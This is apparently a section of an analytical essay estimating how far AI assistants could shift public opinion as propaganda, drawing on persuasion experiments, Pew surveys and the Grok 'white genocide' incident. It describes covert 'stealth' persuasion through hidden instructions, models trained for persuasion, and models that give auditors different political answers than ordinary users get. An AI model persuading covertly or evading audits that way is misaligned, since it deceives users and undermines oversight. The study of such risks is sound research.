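Many randomised trials show that AI changes people's views once they are in a political conversation with it, but there is much less reason to think that people will have such conversations. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude and ranks next to home furnishing as a topic. Only 3 percent of those political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, politics' share rose by about 20 percent, which would still be only about 0.6 percent of conversations.

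### Measuring and adjusting

The American bombing survey judged that the Allies could have damaged German morale far more if they had measured it during the war. A company that runs an AI assistant could measure the assistant's effect on users continuously, which might help it avoid the diminishing returns seen in the bombing.

Velez and colleagues used feedback of this kind in their field experiment. Before it began, they replayed users' real opening messages under draft versions of the hidden instruction. Under the first draft, the AI raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it and 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They then had software rewrite the instruction, and under the final version the AI raised the subject in 30 percent of test conversations on one side and 23 percent on the other. Midway through the experiment, they also changed the home page and the daily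 digest in response to data on how few users had encountered the subject.

Feedback therefore brought the message to more people, but the weekly surveys showed no clear growth in its effect. The researchers were not adjusting the arguments to fit what changed people's minds. Training a model on that information can make its arguments more persuasive. LSE reports that models trained for persuasion were up to 51 percent more convincing than models without that training.

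That training relied on participants who stated their views before and after each chat. People in an enemy country would have good reason not to answer such questions honestly. A company could count clicks or messages instead, but those measure only attention. There is good evidence that feedback helps in experiments, but little that it helps in real campaigns.

### Trust in a daily assistant

Wartime audiences usually knew that a leaflet came from the enemy, and the BBC spent years earning the trust of its foreign listeners. If people trust an AI assistant because it has helped them with work and travel plans, they might drop the caution that limited the effect of earlier propaganda.

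Many people already use AI and could develop that trust. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 13 percent got news from chatbots.

Some people also ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude how to vote. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman.

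People can rely on a chatbot without trusting the company behind it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 59 percent of adults distrust AI companies. But familiarity seems to affect how people see the assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to it, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

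Researchers have not established that this kind of trust makes political persuasion easier. In the basic income experiment, the stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger for choices that people have already asked the AI to help with. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people pick an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book. Few people care much which free book they get, so the result is a poor guide to how they would respond to an attack on their country's government.

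People may also come to depend on an assistant to tell them what is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge claims for themselves. If the assistant's owner later changed its answers, those users would be no better able to notice.

### A few companies and one instruction

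In the German and Rwandan cases, propaganda had an effect when one side controlled the radio. Democracies have many newspapers and broadcasters, which protects them from that kind of control, but the protection could weaken if people came to rely on a few AI companies instead.

No company has a monopoly yet. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives these shares of American adults who ever use each one:

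| Chatbot | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

ChatGPT reaches about nine in ten chatbot users, but many of them use other chatbots too. Only 49 percent of adults use any chatbot, yet the shares of adults using each one add up to 116 percent, so the average user has tried more than two. Germans in 1933 could not switch to a rival radio network as easily.

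The clearest case of a company's chatbot suddenly pushing a political claim is Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, which answers questions on his social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began telling users about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. SpaceDaily reports that when another user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the same subject.

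The episode lasted a few hours. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Newsday (2025) reports that the person was an employee. The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Gonzales recounts that xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

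One employee changed what Grok told people across a whole social network, with far less effort than it took Papen's ministers to centralise German radio. But the change was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once, and nobody seems to have measured whether it convinced anyone. A subtler change might never have made the news, so this episode can't show how often companies slant their chatbots or how well it works.

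The experiment on X's feed algorithm is better evidence that a single platform can shift opinion. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction in seven weeks, more than three times the stealth effect on basic income. The algorithm determines what people read every time they open the feed, whereas the assistant could influence people only when they asked a suitable question.

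### Officials and soldiers

Bombing and propaganda lowered public morale in several countries without changing government policy, because the public did not make the decisions. An attacker who could reach ministers, generals or soldiers through their AI assistants would not need to persuade the public.

Hardly any evidence bears directly on how well AI would persuade government ministers. Hackenburg and colleagues provide limited evidence from a comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. AI's lead was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 points for those at the 25th. But the participants were ordinary British adults with nothing at stake, whereas a minister has advisers, rivals and a department that will want to know the reasons for a decision.

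Historically, soldiers surrendered mainly when their units were falling apart or they were under sustained attack. Talking with an AI might help a soldier who already wanted to surrender, as leaflets promising good treatment may have done. Nothing suggests that it could break up a unit that was winning and still had food and leaders.

### Slow change over years

Eight weeks is short compared with a childhood under Nazi rule. If small effects added up over years, the minimal effects of short campaigns would be weak evidence about a population that grew up with AI assistants.

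Existing studies mostly show effects fading. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think. The chat about Republicans made people feel much warmer towards them, but most of the effect had gone a week later. In Velez and colleagues' smaller test about social media, about a third of the effect remained after eight weeks and less than a fifth after nine.

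Repeated persuasion adds up to much less if its effects fade. Suppose that each eight weeks of stealth persuasion adds 1 percentage point, which was Velez and colleagues' best estimate for the payment question, and that a third of any gain remains eight weeks later. The total would level off at 1.5 points (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on). If nothing faded, it would pass 6 points in the first year.

The effects of AI persuasion faded in experiments, which makes the lower figure more likely for adults, but those experiments studied people who had one chat or used one assistant for a few weeks. No experiment has lasted for years, and none has followed children, whom Nazi schooling seems to have affected most. AI could plausibly change a generation's beliefs, but this hasn't been tested.

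### What AI lacks

Several of the strongest historical effects were backed by force. Bombing gave Germans a reason to believe the BBC, and Rwandan militias could kill people who ignored the radio. A company's AI assistant has neither advantage, so it would probably have less influence than the results from Germany and Rwanda suggest. This limit would not apply to a government that ran an assistant for its own population, or to an attacker that was also bombing the country.

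Competition could limit AI persuasion too, because people can ask a second chatbot to check the first. The conspiracy experiments show that an AI can talk people out of false beliefs. But a rival chatbot might also tell users what they want to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six companies' systems in 7,500 conversations. All six adjusted to the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so when a system doesn't adjust to a user's political opinions, the reason is company policy rather than inability. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when two chatbots argue opposite sides to the same person over several weeks.

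In some experiments, people were persuaded less when they were told that an AI might be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political views by about 48 percent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade reduced the AI's effect by about 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, but only labelling it as AI made no difference.

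*Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect. Warnings may be less effective when one side has much better evidence. Even a warning that halved the 21-point effect of an overt conversation would leave about 10 points.

Someone also has to discover the persuasion before anyone can warn people about it. Outside testers could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models adjust their political answers to the person who seems to be asking. A tester may therefore get different answers than an ordinary user would.

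Finally, users can stop using an AI product. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 percent in one day after OpenAI made a deal with the American defence department. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude, whose maker had lost the contract, overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. But these users were reacting to a public contract, and people can't react to persuasion they haven't noticed.

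A company whose chatbot argues more forcefully risks users noticing the persuasion and liking the chatbot less. In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants rated how much each chatbot was trying to persuade them. The overtly persuasive chatbot scored 1.55 standard deviations above a neutral one, while the stealth assistant scored only 0.13 above it. The researchers also generated overtly persuasive replies to messages the stealth assistant had already answered, then scored both replies with software that predicts which ones users prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67 percent of pairs.

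### A worked estimate

Four numbers give a rough idea of how far one company could shift a country:

population shift = share of adults who use chatbots × one provider's share of those users × effect per user × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that half of adults use chatbots, half of those use one company's assistant, stealth persuasion moves each of that assistant's users by an average of 1 percentage point, and the effect doesn't fade. The average shift across all adults is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 0.25 points. If each of those users instead had one overt conversation with an effect of 21 points, the shift would be 5.25 points.

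Survey figures can replace the two guesses of one half. With 49 percent of adults using chatbots and 44 percent using ChatGPT, the provider's share of users is about 90 percent, and the first two terms multiply to 0.44. For fading, the table uses the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month and about 15 percent after roughly ten. The results, in percentage points, are:

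| Effect per user | Half and half, no fading | Survey shares, no fading | Survey shares, after a month | Survey shares, after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth, best estimate (1 point) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Stealth, upper bound (3.7 points) | 0.93 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| One overt conversation for every user (21 points) | 5.25 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The columns without fading apply if a company continued its campaign until election day, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect at the end of eight continuous weeks. The other columns apply if it stopped early. The lower bound of the stealth effect was −1.6 points, which would mean a shift of 0.7 points in the opposite direction from the one the company wanted.

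Several assumptions remain:

- **Regular use.** Pew counted anyone who ever uses ChatGPT, whereas the experiment paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. If only the quarter of adults who use chatbots daily are affected, and 90 percent of them use ChatGPT, 0.44 falls to 0.22.
- **People who already agree.** The experiment's assistant argued against whatever each user believed. A company pushing everyone the same way would find many users already on its side. If half were, the shift would halve again, to 0.11.
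- **The subject.** The table assumes that views on other subjects shift as easily as views on basic income, which was meant to be an easy case.
- **Fading.** The rates come from overt conversations, and stealth persuasion may fade faster or more slowly.
- **Opposition.** No rival chatbot argues back, nobody issues a warning, and no users leave.

The last row of the table is unrealistic, because most users will never have a long argument about politics with a chatbot. About 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If 90 percent of those people used ChatGPT, and it openly argued with all of them, the shift would be 0.08 × 0.9 × 21, or about 1.5 points.

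Even a 1.5-point effect on votes is probably too high an estimate for a contest between famous candidates. The overt conversation about basic income moved people by the equivalent of 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 to 3.9 points for chatbots arguing for American presidential candidates. If the effect on votes shrank in proportion, it would fall from 1.5 points to between 0.2 and 0.5.

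The estimate depends most on the effect per user. Replacing stealth persuasion with an overt conversation multiplies the estimate by 21, while allowing for ten months of fading divides it by about 7 and counting only daily users divides it by 2. The effect per user depends heavily on whether people have a persuasive conversation, so better data on what they discuss with their assistants would improve the estimate more than another survey of how many people use them.

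### Panics and key people

The formula adds up separate changes of opinion among people with time to think. In a panic, people act within hours and react to one another. If a false report of a bank's collapse led 1 percent of its customers to withdraw their money, the queues might bring out many more. It would not matter if the belief faded the next day. Far more people than usual would also be asking their assistants about the same thing at once, so exposure would be higher than in the field experiment. The Blitz is a reason not to assume that people panic easily, but no experiment on AI persuasion has tested people in an emergency.

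The formula also counts every adult equally. Persuading three members of a group like the one that brought about Japan's surrender could end or prolong a war, but it would barely shift opinion across the population.
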